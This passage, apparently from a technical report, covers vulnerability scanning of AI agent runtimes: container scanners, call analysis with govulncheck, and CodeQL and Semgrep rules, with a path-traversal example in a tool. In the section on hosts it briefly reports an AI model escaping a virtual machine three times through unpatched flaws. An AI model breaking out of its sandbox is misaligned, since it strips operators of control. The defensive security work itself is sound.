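The index is the number of findings two scanners share, divided by the number of different findings they report in total. If one reports 80 findings, the other reports 70, and they share 50, the total is 100 and the index is 50%. Trivy and Grype agreed most, at 69.4%. Counting only vulnerabilities with CVE numbers raised this to 76%, which suggests that naming differences explain some of the disagreement, but only one of the two scanners reported the remaining quarter or so. The seven tools had no finding common to all of them.

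In a poster on this comparison, Churakova (2025) also reports that Trivy's similarity was 37.9% with Snyk, 32.9% with Docker Scout, 16.0% with DepScan and 5.9% with OSV-Scanner. The tools' similarity scores correlated at about 88% with the databases they consult, so much of the disagreement probably comes from the databases. In a separate comparison of Trivy and Grype on 927 images, Boles and colleagues also found that the external databases overlap only partly and often contradict each other.

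These studies measure agreement between scanners, not accuracy. Churakova considered it impractical to establish a reliable set of correct answers because the scanners' reports had so little in common, and Kapelinski and colleagues did not check whether the vulnerabilities were exploitable. A finding that only one scanner reports could be a real flaw that the others missed or a false alarm.

Kapelinski and colleagues recommend using at least two scanners with different databases. This should catch more known flaws, but also produce more false alarms and duplicate entries to sort through. A second scanner would not help with the browser in the hypothetical image if neither scanner could identify it.

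### Base images and the size of a sandbox

A web service needs one program and its libraries, but a coding agent needs much of what a programmer has on a workstation. Dinaburg's list includes downloading, building and debugging software and running services in different configurations. These tasks require compilers, package managers and debugging tools, and often a browser for reading documentation or testing a website. Each of these tools brings in more packages, and the scanner reports a finding for any package that has an advisory.

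Developers usually start from a base image that someone else maintains, and its popularity is a poor guide to how vulnerable it is. Kapelinski and colleagues found almost no correlation between an image's downloads and its number of distinct vulnerabilities (−0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1). Docker Hub's official images had a median of 455 findings, compared with 886 for other images, but these totals count a flaw once for each scanner that reported it.

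Minimal base images contain fewer packages, so there are fewer advisories to handle and an intruder has fewer tools to use. Debian's "slim" images leave out documentation and other optional files. Alpine Linux uses smaller versions of the standard tools and C library, while "distroless" images contain a program's supporting libraries but no shell or package manager.

Minimal images can cause problems for agents. Many ready-made Python packages are built for Debian's larger C library, so on Alpine they need a separate version or have to be compiled. An agent cannot run shell commands in an image without a shell, and developers find such an image harder to debug. It is sensible to put the dispatcher and tool servers in minimal images and keep the compilers and browser in the sandbox, so that the components that hold credentials share an image with fewer packages.

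A low number of findings can be misleading if the scanner cannot identify all the packages in an image. Some build scripts delete the package database to save space. The scanner then has no list of operating-system packages to check and misses vulnerabilities that are still in the image.

Maintainers can also leave specialist packages out of the image and let the agent install them when a task needs them. OpenHands' *Agent Sandboxing* recommends a private registry with copies of only the necessary packages, so that the agent can install software without internet access. Leaving these packages out makes the image smaller, but an image scan won't cover the packages in the registry, which need their own regular scan.

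### Rescanning and rebuilding

A release can pass its scan on Monday and have a critical finding on Tuesday, even though its image has not changed, because someone published an advisory overnight. Maintainers can detect such findings by rescanning each supported release daily or weekly. A saved SBOM lets them do so without downloading the image.

In the Docker Hub collection, images updated within the past year had a median of 414 vulnerabilities, compared with 1,085 for older ones. Some of this difference may reflect the kind of project that stops updating its images, but unchanged packages also accumulate advisories over time.

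Flaws in base images spread to the images built on them. Kapelinski and colleagues found that 23,013 of the images they scanned contained the same flaw in the compression library zlib, and at least 1.1 million other images build on the affected layers. Repairing a base image leaves these images unchanged until each maintainer rebuilds on the new base and publishes the result.

Caching can prevent a rebuild from updating anything. Docker normally reuses a stored layer when the instruction that produced it and the layers below it are unchanged. An instruction to install the latest Debian updates has the same text each time, so Docker may reuse last month's result. Sambee's *Container Image Security and Artifact Integrity* describes how the program, which is distributed as a container image, passes a changing value into its build to force a fresh installation of the Debian packages. The other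 layers can still come from the cache, which saves time.

Sambee's automated workflow builds the image from the current source code once a week and scans the Intel-type and ARM versions separately. It fails if Trivy finds a high or critical vulnerability with an available fix. Maintainers can suppress a finding, but they must give a reason and an expiry date, after which the finding returns. The scan ignores vulnerabilities without a fix, since a rebuild could not remove them. Ignoring them is riskier for a sandbox, because maintainers could still remove the affected package or block access to it until a fix is available.

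The weekly scan can also miss vulnerabilities in published releases because it checks a new build. If Debian repairs a library after a release, the scheduled build installs the repaired version, Trivy finds no problem, and the workflow passes, but users still have the published image with the old library. To detect this, Sambee would need to scan the published image as well and treat a difference between the two results as a reason to publish a new image.

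### What lies outside the image

A container uses its host's kernel, so the image has no kernel to scan, but scanners can still report kernel vulnerabilities in it. On Debian, installing a C compiler usually also installs header files built from the kernel's source package. A scanner that matches on source packages may then list hundreds of kernel vulnerabilities for an image that contains only the headers. These findings don't show whether the host's kernel is patched.

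The host therefore needs its own scans and updates. In August 2026, Dinaburg, of the security firm Trail of Bits, reported that an AI model had escaped from a virtual machine three times, partly through flaws that already had fixes. Delays in patching the host can thus weaken an agent's sandbox.

The software that creates and isolates containers also needs patching. Rebuilding the sandbox image would not have fixed any of three flaws in Docker Sandboxes, a product for running agents in isolated environments. *CVE-2026-18171* (2026), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes one that left a host folder writable when the operator had attached it as read-only. In September, The Hacker News' *Critical Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious Guest Code Read and Modify macOS* (2026) reported the other two, which could expose host files or communication channels outside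 the workspace. Version 0.42.0 fixed both of these.

Launch settings determine which folders and ports a container can access and which user its programs run as. If an image doesn't specify a default user, programs run as the administrator, root. Kapelinski and colleagues found that 79.1% of the images they examined did not specify one. A checker can detect a missing default user in the image, but the person or program that starts the container can override the default and add folders and ports not listed in the image.

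OpenClaw's early sandbox code did not check Docker settings, a flaw recorded as CVE-2026-27002. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-27002* (2026), version 2026.2.15 rejects configurations that share the host's network or switch off two of Linux's restrictions on programs, seccomp and AppArmor. It checks the settings again when it assembles the command that creates the container. OpenClaw's security audit also reports dangerous settings, so users can find them in an existing installation.

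Developers sometimes ship software with unsafe default settings. The launch file that came with the agent server Letta did not turn on password protection in versions up to 0.16.8, a flaw that OffSeq's *CVE-2026-77936* (2026) rates critical. The image could have had this flaw even if every package in it was current. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-81735* describes a similar fault in the desktop agent UI-TARS-desktop, whose tool servers accepted connections from other machines without requiring credentials.

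An OpenHands advisory published on 26 October 2026 (CVE-2026-112346, GHSA-rp7h-crm7-h5qj, severity 9.8) shows how long a scanner can miss such a fault. De Villa (2026) summarizes the advisory in *Audio overview*. OpenHands' software development kit (SDK) can start a sandbox with Docker or with Apptainer, a container system common in scientific computing. SDK versions before 1.52.0 could expose the sandbox's control server to other machines without authentication. Anyone who could connect might run commands as root inside the sandbox, change files in the attached workspace and read stored credentials. De Villa found no evidence of attacks.

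OpenHands released version 1.52.0 on 5 October, three weeks before the advisory. During those weeks, a scanner could have listed the SDK and its version without reporting this flaw, because no database entry linked the flaw to the SDK. Even after publication, a scan of the sandbox image would miss the flaw if the SDK was installed only on the machine that launches the sandbox, so the maintainers would have to scan that machine too.

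The fixed version, 1.52.0, may not remove the flaw completely. It restricts the ports that Docker opens to the local machine. But according to De Villa, an independent examination on 27 October found that the Apptainer launcher was unchanged and that an empty list of keys could still disable authentication. A scanner that uses the advisory's version range would stop reporting the flaw after the upgrade regardless. Operators can test their own installation by checking which addresses the control server listens on and confirming that it refuses a request without a key.

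## Govulncheck and call analysis

Matching versions can show that a runtime includes a vulnerable library, but not whether the runtime can execute the vulnerable function. Many libraries have hundreds of functions, and a program may call only a few. Call analysis builds a call graph, in which each function is a point and each possible call is an arrow from the caller to the function it calls. A vulnerable function is reachable if a chain of arrows leads to it from an entry point, such as the function where the program starts.

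Govulncheck does this for programs in the Go language. The Go team develops both the tool and the vulnerability database on which it depends.

### The Go vulnerability database

Call analysis needs the name of the vulnerable function, and most advisories give only a package, a range of versions and a description in prose. The Go team collects reports from the NVD, GitHub's advisory database and package maintainers, then adds the affected functions in a form that programs can read. Here is part of an entry for an invented library that unpacks archives:

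```json
{
  "id": "GO-2026-0000",
  "affected": [{
    "package": { "name": "example.com/archive", "ecosystem": "Go" },
    "ranges": [{
      "type": "SEMVER",
      "events": [{ "introduced": "0" }, { "fixed": "1.4.2" }]
    }],
    "ecosystem_specific": {
      "imports": [{
        "path": "example.com/archive/zip",
        "symbols": ["Extract"]
      }]
    }
  }]
}
```

A Go module is one or more packages that developers publish together under one version number. This entry covers every version of the module `example.com/archive` before 1.4.2, but only the function `Extract` in its `zip` package. An entry can also limit a flaw to certain operating systems or processor types. If an entry lists no functions, govulncheck flags every program that imports the package, according to a comment in Go's code.

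Some entries come straight from a CVE record or a GitHub advisory without human checking, and Go labels these "unreviewed". When a library has its own version numbering scheme, the entry may list all versions as affected, so govulncheck keeps reporting the flaw after the fix.

The Go vulnerability database deliberately excludes flaws in code that other Go programs cannot import, such as the main package of a finished program. If a tool server written in Go has a path traversal flaw there, GitHub may publish an advisory while the Go database has no entry, and govulncheck would not report the flaw. The database also excludes flaws in code written in other languages, such as a C++ library.

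Entries in the Go vulnerability database have no severity scores. The Go team argues that severity depends on how the code is used. For example, a crash in a parser may be critical if the parser reads untrusted input, but trivial if it reads only local configuration files. A pipeline that blocks releases by severity must therefore get scores from another database.

### From source code to a call path

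A developer runs `govulncheck ./...` in the project's folder. The tool loads the project's packages and everything they import. Go's source code (2021) shows that the tool then builds the call graph while fetching the known vulnerabilities for the project's modules. If no imported package has a known vulnerability, the tool finishes without waiting for the graph.

Otherwise, govulncheck traces calls backwards from the vulnerable functions to find every function that could lead to them. It then traces calls forwards from the entry points in that set. It reports each vulnerable function it reaches as a finding and prints a short summary of one call path as evidence. The entry points are the main function, the initialization functions that run at startup, and the project's exported functions and methods, which other packages can call.

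The strength of a finding depends on its level. At the module level, the project depends on an affected version of `example.com/archive` but may use none of the affected code. At the package level, the project or one of its libraries imports the `zip` package. At the function level, govulncheck has found a call path to `Extract`. A scanner that only matches versions produces only module-level findings.

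Building the call graph is the hard part, because a program often chooses which function to call while it runs. Go code can call a method through an interface, which accepts any type that has the required methods. A simple algorithm assumes that the call could reach every such type in the program. Govulncheck uses Variable Type Analysis, which tracks the types that can reach each variable. This analysis needs a rough initial call graph, so govulncheck builds one with the simple algorithm and refines it twice. In an example from Go's explanation of the method, the simple algorithm reports a path that no run could take, and Variable Type Analysis correctly omits it.

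The analysis tracks types but not values, so it can still report impossible paths, for instance when an `if` statement always blocks the call. It should rarely miss a possible call. Go's *package vta* (2022) describes the algorithm as sound, meaning that it misses no possible call, if the initial graph is sound and the program uses neither reflection nor the `unsafe` package. Reflection lets a program look up types and methods while it runs, and `unsafe` bypasses Go's type rules.

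### Source mode and binary mode

Govulncheck can also examine a compiled program. In binary mode, it reads the program's symbol table, a list of the functions that the compiler included, and compares it with the database. A compiled program has no detailed record of calls, so this mode prints no call paths and can flag functions that are in the file but unreachable. If someone has stripped out the symbol table, govulncheck reports all known vulnerabilities in the modules the program depends on.

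Binary mode has an advantage for checking releases. According to Go's manual (2022), it uses the Go version that built the program, while source mode uses the version installed on the machine that runs the scan. If a developer scans with a current version of Go but the release server compiles with an older one, source mode could miss a flaw in the older standard library that users receive.

The two modes also miss different vulnerabilities. The Go project updated its manual to clarify that the limitations involving reflection and `unsafe` apply only to source mode. A function called only by reflection is still in the compiled file, so binary mode can report it. Running both makes sense because source mode provides the call paths and binary mode checks the file that users will install.

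Govulncheck returns a failure exit code when it finds a vulnerability, but only with its normal text output. With JSON, SARIF or VEX output, which other programs can read, it returns a success code regardless of the number of findings. A pipeline that switches to one of these formats and still relies on the exit code will approve a release even when govulncheck finds vulnerabilities in it. Govulncheck also has no way to silence a finding that the maintainers have already judged harmless.

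### A dispatcher with a tool registry

An agent runtime's dispatcher chooses a function by the name in the model's tool call, so no line of code calls a particular tool directly. This invented Go dispatcher keeps its tools in a registry:

```go
var tools = map[string]func(Args) (string, error){
    "fetch_page": fetchPage,
    "unpack":     unpackArchive,
}

func dispatch(call ToolCall) (string, error) {
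    handler, ok := tools[call.Name]
    if !ok {
        return "", errUnknownTool
    }
    return handler(call.Args)
}
```

Suppose `unpackArchive` calls the vulnerable `Extract`. Govulncheck cannot determine which name the model will send, but it treats calls through function values conservatively. Either function in the registry can end up in `handler`, so the call graph should have an arrow from `dispatch` to each of them. The path then runs from `main` through `dispatch` and `unpackArchive` to `Extract`.

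The same caution produces false alarms. If the operator's tool policy denies `unpack`, nobody can trigger the flaw through this dispatcher, but the path is still in the code, and a call graph doesn't account for configuration. *SCARVA* (2026) describes a similar case in the database MongoDB, which contains reachable, vulnerable code from the Brotli compression library that the default configuration never selects.

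A dispatcher might instead use reflection to find a method whose name matches the tool call. Source mode's call graph then has no edge from the dispatcher to the tool. Source mode may still find the flaw if the method is exported and belongs to a library package under scan, because it treats such methods as entry points. Otherwise, it reports the flaw at the package level instead of the function level, and a pipeline that blocks releases only for function-level findings lets the release through. Replacing reflection with an explicit registry would make the calls visible to the analysis, and probably to human reviewers.

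A tool that runs as a separate process is outside the call graph, no matter how the dispatcher finds it. When the runtime starts a tool server, govulncheck can follow the code only as far as the standard library function that launches the program. Maintainers can run govulncheck separately on a tool server written in Go, but they need another analysis tool for a Python server or a shell command that starts a C program. A clean result for the dispatcher therefore covers only a small part of the code that a tool call can run.

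### Python and JavaScript

OpenClaw gets its JavaScript libraries from npm, and much other agent software is in Python. Tools for these languages lack function names to search for. Developers of major SBOM tools confirmed to Zhou and colleagues that this gap is a known bottleneck. Python and JavaScript also let programs pass functions around and create them at runtime more freely than Go does, so their call graphs are less complete.

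Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski (2026), in *When Static Reachability Says No*, tested how often a verdict of "not reachable" is wrong for Python. They used Joern, an open-source code analysis tool, to build call graphs for two command-line programs, then ran the programs and recorded which functions executed. Any function that runs is reachable, so if the graph had ruled it out, the graph was wrong.

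In asciinema, which records terminal sessions, the graph labelled 123 of 134 functions unreachable, but 113 of those ran. The project's test script alone ran 86 of them. In the other program, Sublist3r, 19 of the 24 functions labelled unreachable ran. A separate scanner had reported six possible security flaws in the two programs' own code. The graph labelled five of these unreachable, but all five were in functions that ran.

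Much of the error in asciinema came from its command dispatch, which works like a tool registry. The program stores a class for each command, picks one based on what the user typed, and runs it. Joern missed that step, so everything called through it seemed unreachable. Adding four missing calls to the call graph, three of them in the dispatch, made 50 of the 113 functions reachable. In a minimal test, Joern also missed a function that the program looked up by name in a dictionary, which is how the Go dispatcher above works.

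These error rates are probably higher than usual, since the researchers chose the two programs partly because Joern's graphs disagreed with hand-drawn ones. They also tried a rule that changes doubtful "not reachable" verdicts to "unknown". It corrected 62 of the 113 wrong verdicts in asciinema but none of the five on security flaws.

Results for JavaScript are mixed. *SCARVA* reports that VulTracer, a tool that links the call graphs of separate packages, removes 94% of the false positives of npm's built-in vulnerability check. That figure doesn't measure how many real alerts VulTracer also removes. Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski cite another npm tool, SōjiTantei, which missed 47.6% of the cases that a manual check found.

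*CAPE* (Podder, Koscinski and Ray, 2026) analysed reachability in 30 open-source applications, most of them for AI, including OpenClaw and OpenHands. It classed 43.3% of 6,138 scanner alerts as unreachable. The share was about 53% for TypeScript and JavaScript projects, which often install many development dependencies, and 27.4% for Python projects. But it varied widely between individual projects, with 8.7% for OpenClaw (14 of 161 alerts) and 58.8% for OpenHands.

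CAPE checks whether a program can reach the affected library, not the vulnerable function, so the other 147 OpenClaw alerts may include many flaws in functions that OpenClaw never calls. Podder and colleagues describe the unreachable alerts as false positives that no run could trigger, but acknowledge that their analysis can miss calls chosen during a run. CAPE therefore moves the unreachable alerts down the list instead of deleting them.

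### The study of 2,414 repositories

Zhou and colleagues measured how many version-matching alerts are false and how many of these false alerts call analysis removes. They scanned the SBOMs from their lock-file test with Grype and Trivy. Grype reported 5,615 vulnerabilities in 496 repositories, and Trivy reported 5,555 in 486.

Checking all of these by hand was impractical, so the researchers examined 16 repositories, four each in Python, Rust, Ruby and PHP. For each language, they chose three repositories with alert counts at or near the median and one at random. (Some passages of the paper mention only four repositories, but its table of results lists 16.) When an advisory named the vulnerable functions, they searched the project's code for references to them. Otherwise, they read the code to judge whether the flaw was present.

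The two scanners together reported 113 vulnerabilities in the 16 repositories. The researchers confirmed nine, and the other 104 (92.0%) were false alarms. Twelve of the repositories had no confirmed vulnerability. In one Ruby project, ten alerts concerned activesupport, a large library for web applications. Almost all described attacks over HTTP, but the project used only a small, unrelated part of the library and never loaded the vulnerable modules.

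The researchers then removed alerts for functions that the projects never used, and report that this eliminated 61.9% of the false alarms. With rounded figures, out of 100 alerts, 8 are real and 92 are false. Call analysis removes about 57 of the false ones, which leaves 35. If all the real alerts survive, precision, the share of alerts that are real, rises from 8% to

8 / (8 + 35) ≈ 19%

The maintainers now have 43 alerts to check instead of 100, but about four in five are still false.

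The paper's table gives a slightly better result. After pruning, 42 alerts remain, nine of them real, so precision is 21.4%. The analysis removed 71 of the 104 false alarms, or 68.3%. The published 61.9% is closer to the reduction in all alerts, which is 71 of 113, or 62.8%. The discrepancy hardly affects the conclusion.

Zhou and colleagues also automated the analysis for 12 well-known Go projects, using the Go database and the symbol tables of the compiled programs. This cut the number of alerts by 74.4%, from 121 to 31, and from ten to one for the monitoring program Prometheus. They describe the 90 removed alerts as false positives but report no manual check of them.

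### Whether the real alerts survive

The precision of 19% depends on call analysis never removing a real alert. In the study, it kept the alerts for all nine confirmed vulnerabilities, but this is weak evidence because the researchers confirmed many alerts by looking for references to the vulnerable function, and call analysis kept alerts on nearly the same basis. A flaw that the program reached by a hidden route could have failed both tests and been counted as a correctly removed false alarm. The study also excluded reflection and code loaded at runtime.

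Precision is a poor way to detect such losses. If call analysis removed half of the real alerts, leaving 4 real and 35 false ones, precision would still rise from 8% to about 10%. It rises whenever the analysis keeps a larger share of the real alerts than of the false ones. A tool can therefore gain precision while hiding serious flaws, so its recall, the share of real vulnerabilities it reports, matters too.

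*VEX-Bench* (Shi, Tsien and colleagues, 2026) provides a more independent test. Security experts examined 75 pairs of a real project and a known vulnerability in one of its libraries, and judged whether the project was affected. The paper's figures imply that seven of the 30 Go projects were affected. The researchers tested govulncheck and Google's OSV-Scanner, running the latter both with version matching alone and with call analysis added.

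| Tool on the 30 Go cases | Projects analysed | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSV-Scanner, versions only | 30 | 100% | 24.1% |
| OSV-Scanner with call analysis | 30 | 85.7% | 28.6% |
| Govulncheck | 19 | 28.6% | 22.2% |

Call analysis in OSV-Scanner removed 7 of 22 false alarms, but also 1 of 7 real alerts. Applying that rate of loss to the earlier calculation would lower precision from 19% to about 16%. With only seven affected projects, the true rate could be much higher or lower.

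Govulncheck did worse mainly because it needs a project that builds, and 11 of the 30 did not. It found two of the seven affected projects. The published accuracy implies that it missed one in a completed scan and could not analyse the other four. Maintainers can usually get their own runtime to build, so they can probably expect higher recall. As with image scans, they still have to treat an incomplete scan as a failure.

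The same benchmark tested language-model agents, which can read a project's code and look up the advisory without a database of function names. Across all 75 cases in Go, Python and Java, Claude Opus 4.6 had 87.9% recall and 76.3% precision, at about $0.60 per case. GPT-5.5 had 72.7% recall and 88.7% precision, at about $1.08 per case. Version matching with OSV-Scanner had 77.3% recall and 27.4% precision. The agents were much better than OSV-Scanner at recognizing false alarms, but each still dismissed or failed to assess some real vulnerabilities.

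## CodeQL and the runtime's own code

SBOMs, image scanners and govulncheck all depend on published advisories. A missing permission check in the runtime's own dispatcher has no advisory until someone finds it, so maintainers also need tools that search source code for unreported flaws. CodeQL, which GitHub develops, and Semgrep do this without running the program. Both come with rules for common mistakes, and developers can add their own.

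### From source code to a database

In the first of a CodeQL analysis's three steps, an extractor builds a database from the program's source files, according to GitHub's *About CodeQL*. For a compiled language such as Java, the extractor monitors the normal build and records each file the compiler processes. For JavaScript or Python, it reads the files directly. The database holds the structure of the code, the possible orders in which statements run, and the ways values move between them. In a Java database, for example, one table has a row for every expression and another a row for every statement.

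Each CodeQL database covers one language at one point in time. A runtime with a TypeScript core and Python tool servers therefore needs two databases, and a query on one cannot follow a value into the other.

CodeQL then runs queries over the database. Each query describes a pattern in a language called QL and returns every place in the code that matches. Finally, CodeQL turns the results into alerts that developers can read next to the code. Some alerts mark a single line, while others list each step in a value's path through the code.

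Semgrep works more directly on the text of the program. A typical rule is a fragment of code with placeholders, and the tool looks for code with the same structure. The rule can exclude matches inside a known safe wrapper. A separate kind of rule follows untrusted data through the body of a function.

### Sources, sinks and sanitizers

In many vulnerabilities, data that an outsider controls reaches an operation where it can do harm. The place where the data enters is the source, and the operation is the sink. A sanitizer is code between them that makes the data safe. Taint tracking follows data from sources to sinks and reports each path that has no sanitizer.

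CodeQL tracks values with a data flow graph, in which the points are expressions and parameters and the arrows show where a value can go next. Ordinary data flow analysis follows a value only while it stays the same. In `y = x + 1`, an example from GitHub's *About data flow analysis*, it would track `x` but not `y`. Taint tracking continues to `y`, because whoever controls `x` also influences `y`. File paths need this extra step, since joining a folder and a file name produces a new string.

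CodeQL's local data flow analysis stays within one function and is fast. Global analysis also follows values through function calls and object properties, which takes more time and memory and sometimes reports paths the program could never take.

CodeQL also needs a model of any library function whose source code it does not have. The model might specify that a tainted argument produces a tainted result. Without a model, CodeQL stops tracking the data at the call. GitHub's *Analyzing data flow in JavaScript and TypeScript* illustrates this with an invented package that resolves symbolic links, which are files that point to another location. Adding the package to a vulnerable program makes the alert disappear, although the program is still vulnerable.

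### A file name from the model

This invented tool lets a model save a note in the user's workspace:

```js
const fs = require("fs/promises");
const path = require("path");

async function createNote(call, workspace) {
  const { filename, text } = call.arguments;
  const target = path.join(workspace, filename);
  await fs.writeFile(target, text);
}
```

The function does not check that `target` is inside the workspace. A file name containing `..` can point outside the workspace, so this is a path traversal vulnerability (CWE-22).

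CodeQL has a standard query for this class, `js/path-injection`. GitHub's *Uncontrolled data used in path expression* gives it a severity of 7.5 and rates its precision as high. But it starts from data that CodeQL recognizes as user-controlled, which in a web application mostly means incoming requests. A tool call comes back from a model provider in reply to the runtime's own request. CodeQL has an optional setting that treats such responses as untrusted, but a runtime that receives them through a provider's library may still need its own source. A custom query can define one:

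```ql
import javascript

module ToolFileConfig implements DataFlow::ConfigSig {
  predicate isSource(DataFlow::Node node) {
    exists(DataFlow::ParameterNode p |
      p.getName() = "call" and
      node = p.getAPropertyRead("arguments")
              .getAPropertyRead("filename")
    )
  }

  predicate isSink(DataFlow::Node node) {
    node = DataFlow::moduleMember("fs/promises", "writeFile")
             .getACall().getArgument(0)
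  }

  predicate isBarrier(DataFlow::Node node) {
    node.(DataFlow::CallNode).getCalleeName() = "resolveInside"
  }
}

module ToolFileFlow = TaintTracking::Global<ToolFileConfig>;

from DataFlow::Node source, DataFlow::Node sink
where ToolFileFlow::flow(source, sink)
select sink, "A tool call controls this file path."
```

The source is the `filename` in a tool call's arguments, and the sink is the first argument of `writeFile`. CodeQL already has a model of Node.js's `path` library, so the taint passes through `path.join` and the query reports the write. "Barrier" is CodeQL's term for a point where tracking stops. Here it is any call to `resolveInside`, a function that the original code lacks and the corrected code adds:

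```js
async function resolveInside(workspace, name) {
  const root = await fs.realpath(workspace);
  const target = path.resolve(root, name);
  const folder = await fs.realpath(path.dirname(target));
  if (folder !== root && !folder.startsWith(root + path.sep)) {
    throw new Error("path outside the workspace");
  }
  return path.join(folder, path.basename(target));
}

async function createNote(call, workspace) {
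  const { filename, text } = call.arguments;
  const target = await resolveInside(workspace, filename);
  await fs.writeFile(target, text, { flag: "wx" });
}
```

`realpath` replaces symbolic links with the locations they point to, so a link inside the workspace cannot make an outside folder appear to be inside it. The comparison includes the separator after the folder name because otherwise `/work/project-old` would pass as part of `/work/project`. The `wx` flag makes the write fail if anything with that name already exists, including a link. A small gap remains because another program could replace a folder with a link between the check and the write. This type of flaw is classified as CWE-367. Closing the gap requires help from the operating system or the sandbox.

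The query no longer reports `createNote`, but only because the code calls a function with the right name. CodeQL does not check whether `resolveInside` works. If someone deleted the `if` statement in that function, the path traversal vulnerability would come back and the query would still find nothing. Declaring a function as a sanitizer assumes that it works, so somebody has to review and test it.

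Maintainers may not need to write a full query for each tool. Since CodeQL 2.26.3, announced in August (GitHub, 2026), a custom model can declare sources and sinks among the functions that a particular project file exports. If one file dispatches all tool calls, a few lines in a custom model could make those calls a source for the standard queries.

### ClawAudit's five boundaries

Zhang and colleagues built ClawAudit to cover such flaws across a whole runtime. To decide what to look for, they used STRIDE, a threat-modelling method that sorts threats into six types and applies those types wherever data enters a more trusted part of a system. They left out denial of service, which mostly shows up only while a program runs, and repudiation, which concerns audit logs. They split tampering in two, because a check on text that enters a prompt does not protect a value that enters a shell, and ended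 up with five trust boundaries.

| What crosses the boundary | What the runtime has to establish | Semgrep rules | CodeQL queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, into a prompt or memory | The text is safe among trusted instructions | 3 | 4 |
| A value, into execution | The value is safe to run or load | 5 | 3 |
| An action, onto local resources | The action stays within its sandbox, path and size limits | 14 | 12 |
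| Data, out to a network or log | The address, log line or error message is safe to send | 13 | 7 |
| A caller, into a handler | The caller may use this function | 9 | 4 |

Three more Semgrep rules deal with scripts in web pages, bringing the totals to 47 rules and 30 queries. Each rule cites at least one OpenClaw advisory it was derived from.

Most of them look for a missing safeguard and do not track taint. One of ClawAudit's CodeQL queries would flag the first version of `createNote`. It searches for calls to `path.join` with an argument whose name suggests outside control, such as `filename` or `userpath`, and reports the call if the surrounding function does not call a containment check such as `realpath` or `startsWith`. Renaming the variable to `note` would hide the flaw from this query, and so would an unrelated call to `startsWith` in the same function. The taint query would find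 the flaw in both cases, but the ClawAudit query runs much faster and does not need a list of every place where untrusted data enters.

### Results on later advisories

The benchmark consists of the 446 OpenClaw advisories that had a traceable fix and usable source code. For each one, Zhang and colleagues downloaded the pre-fix versions of the files that the fix changed. They wrote the rules from the 229 advisories published before 1 April 2026. They collected the other 217 only after finishing the rules, and ran the tools on those just once.

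The standard configurations were Semgrep Pro, with about 2,815 rules, and CodeQL's extended security suite for JavaScript, with 104 queries. An advisory counted as detected if the tool reported at least one finding in any file the fix changed.

| Configuration | Recall on the earlier 229 | Recall on the later 217 |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep Pro | 25.3% | 21.7% |
| Semgrep Pro with ClawAudit | 65.5% | 66.8% |
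| CodeQL extended suite | 12.2% | 13.8% |
| CodeQL extended suite with ClawAudit | 79.0% | 75.1% |

Together, the two standard configurations detected only 31.3% of the later advisories. ClawAudit's rules did about as well on these as on the advisories they were based on, which suggests that the rules catch recurring mistakes. However, both sets of advisories come from the same project, with the same developers and naming habits, and Zhang and colleagues did not test the rules on another runtime.

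The largest gain was for symbolic links that lead outside a permitted folder. Standard Semgrep detected none of the 15 advisories in this class and standard CodeQL detected three, but with ClawAudit each detected 13. In the largest class, incorrect authorization, CodeQL with ClawAudit detected 80.5% of advisories and Semgrep with ClawAudit detected 58.4%. The permission check is often in a helper function, and a CodeQL query can recognize a call to that helper anywhere in the surrounding function, while Semgrep's rules cover less of the context.

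Zhang and colleagues counted detections generously. They matched findings to whole files because a fix often moves code around or repairs a different line from the one a tool would flag. But this means a finding about harmless code elsewhere in the file also counts. The benchmark has no repaired files, so it cannot show how often this happened. A simple control would be to run the same rules on each file after its fix, because a rule that still reports the same lines has not detected the vulnerability.

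### Why the standard rules miss so much

Standard rule sets mainly cover web applications. They define an incoming request as a source and a database query or a web page as a sink. An agent runtime has other sources, such as tool arguments, retrieved documents and saved memory, and other sinks, such as a skill loader. Generic rules also don't list the runtime's own safeguards, such as OpenClaw's helper functions `isPrivateIp` and `redactUrl`, as functions that make a value safe.

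Many of the flaws also involve no dangerous data flow. When authorization is missing, the runtime performs a normal operation for someone who should not be allowed to request it. CodeQL's standard suite detected none of the 18 advisories in the corresponding class, CWE-285. ClawAudit's queries, which look for handlers without a permission check, raised the number detected to 15.

The benchmark may have put the standard queries at a disadvantage. Each snapshot contains only the files that the fix changed, less than 30 kB on average. If untrusted data entered through another file, a global taint query had no source to start from. ClawAudit's queries mostly examine one function at a time, so the missing files affect them less.

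Zhang and colleagues ran the 104 standard CodeQL queries on the whole OpenClaw program, using a database of 16,433 JavaScript and TypeScript files built from its repository as of 5 June 2026. They allowed four hours per query on a 64-core machine, and 21 queries did not finish. These included the queries for two common flaws in agent runtimes, command injection and server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes the runtime send a request to an address of their choice.

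Global taint tracking must check every route from every source to every sink, and the number of routes can grow very quickly in a large program. Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures to OpenClaw's flow graph, which is denser and has longer paths than those of the web servers the queries were designed for. ClawAudit's own queries finished in seconds or minutes. The timeouts do not explain the low recall in the benchmark, because every query finished on the small snapshots. They were also observed with only one program and one version of CodeQL, so other runtimes may not have the same problem. GitHub recommends more specific sources and sinks for global queries, and a query limited to tool arguments and file writes has far fewer routes to check.

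CodeQL has changed since the December 2025 version used in this test. In July, GitHub (2026) announced version 2.26.0, which adds a query, `js/system-prompt-injection`, to report user-provided text that reaches a model's system prompt. For Python, GitHub has an experimental query for prompt injection and models of the `openai` and `agents` libraries. These queries cover the model's input, but the flaw in `createNote` concerns its output. They would probably not change ClawAudit's baseline much, since few OpenClaw advisories concern the text that the model reads.

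### Incomplete denylists

Some flaws have no recognizable form in the code. For example, a runtime may have a list of environment variables that a tool call must not set. If the list lacks a dangerous name, the vulnerable code differs from the correct code only by that missing entry. A rule can find the missing entry only if its author already knows what the list should contain. This type of flaw is classified as CWE-184.

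ClawAudit raised recall on the 16 advisories in this class from 12.5% to 37.5% with Semgrep and 50% with CodeQL. These results are among its lowest, but they are still surprisingly high, because Zhang and colleagues describe such code as syntactically indistinguishable from correct code. A rule based on syntax should find almost none of these flaws. At least some of the eight CodeQL detections probably came from other findings in the same files. The same may be true of other classes, where it is harder to notice.

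Zhang and colleagues suggest finding such gaps by collecting the expected entries from earlier advisories. Developers can often avoid the problem by listing what is permitted instead. If a list of permitted variables is missing an entry, a legitimate command fails and somebody complains, whereas a gap in a denylist goes unnoticed until an attacker or a researcher finds it.

### Precision in live code

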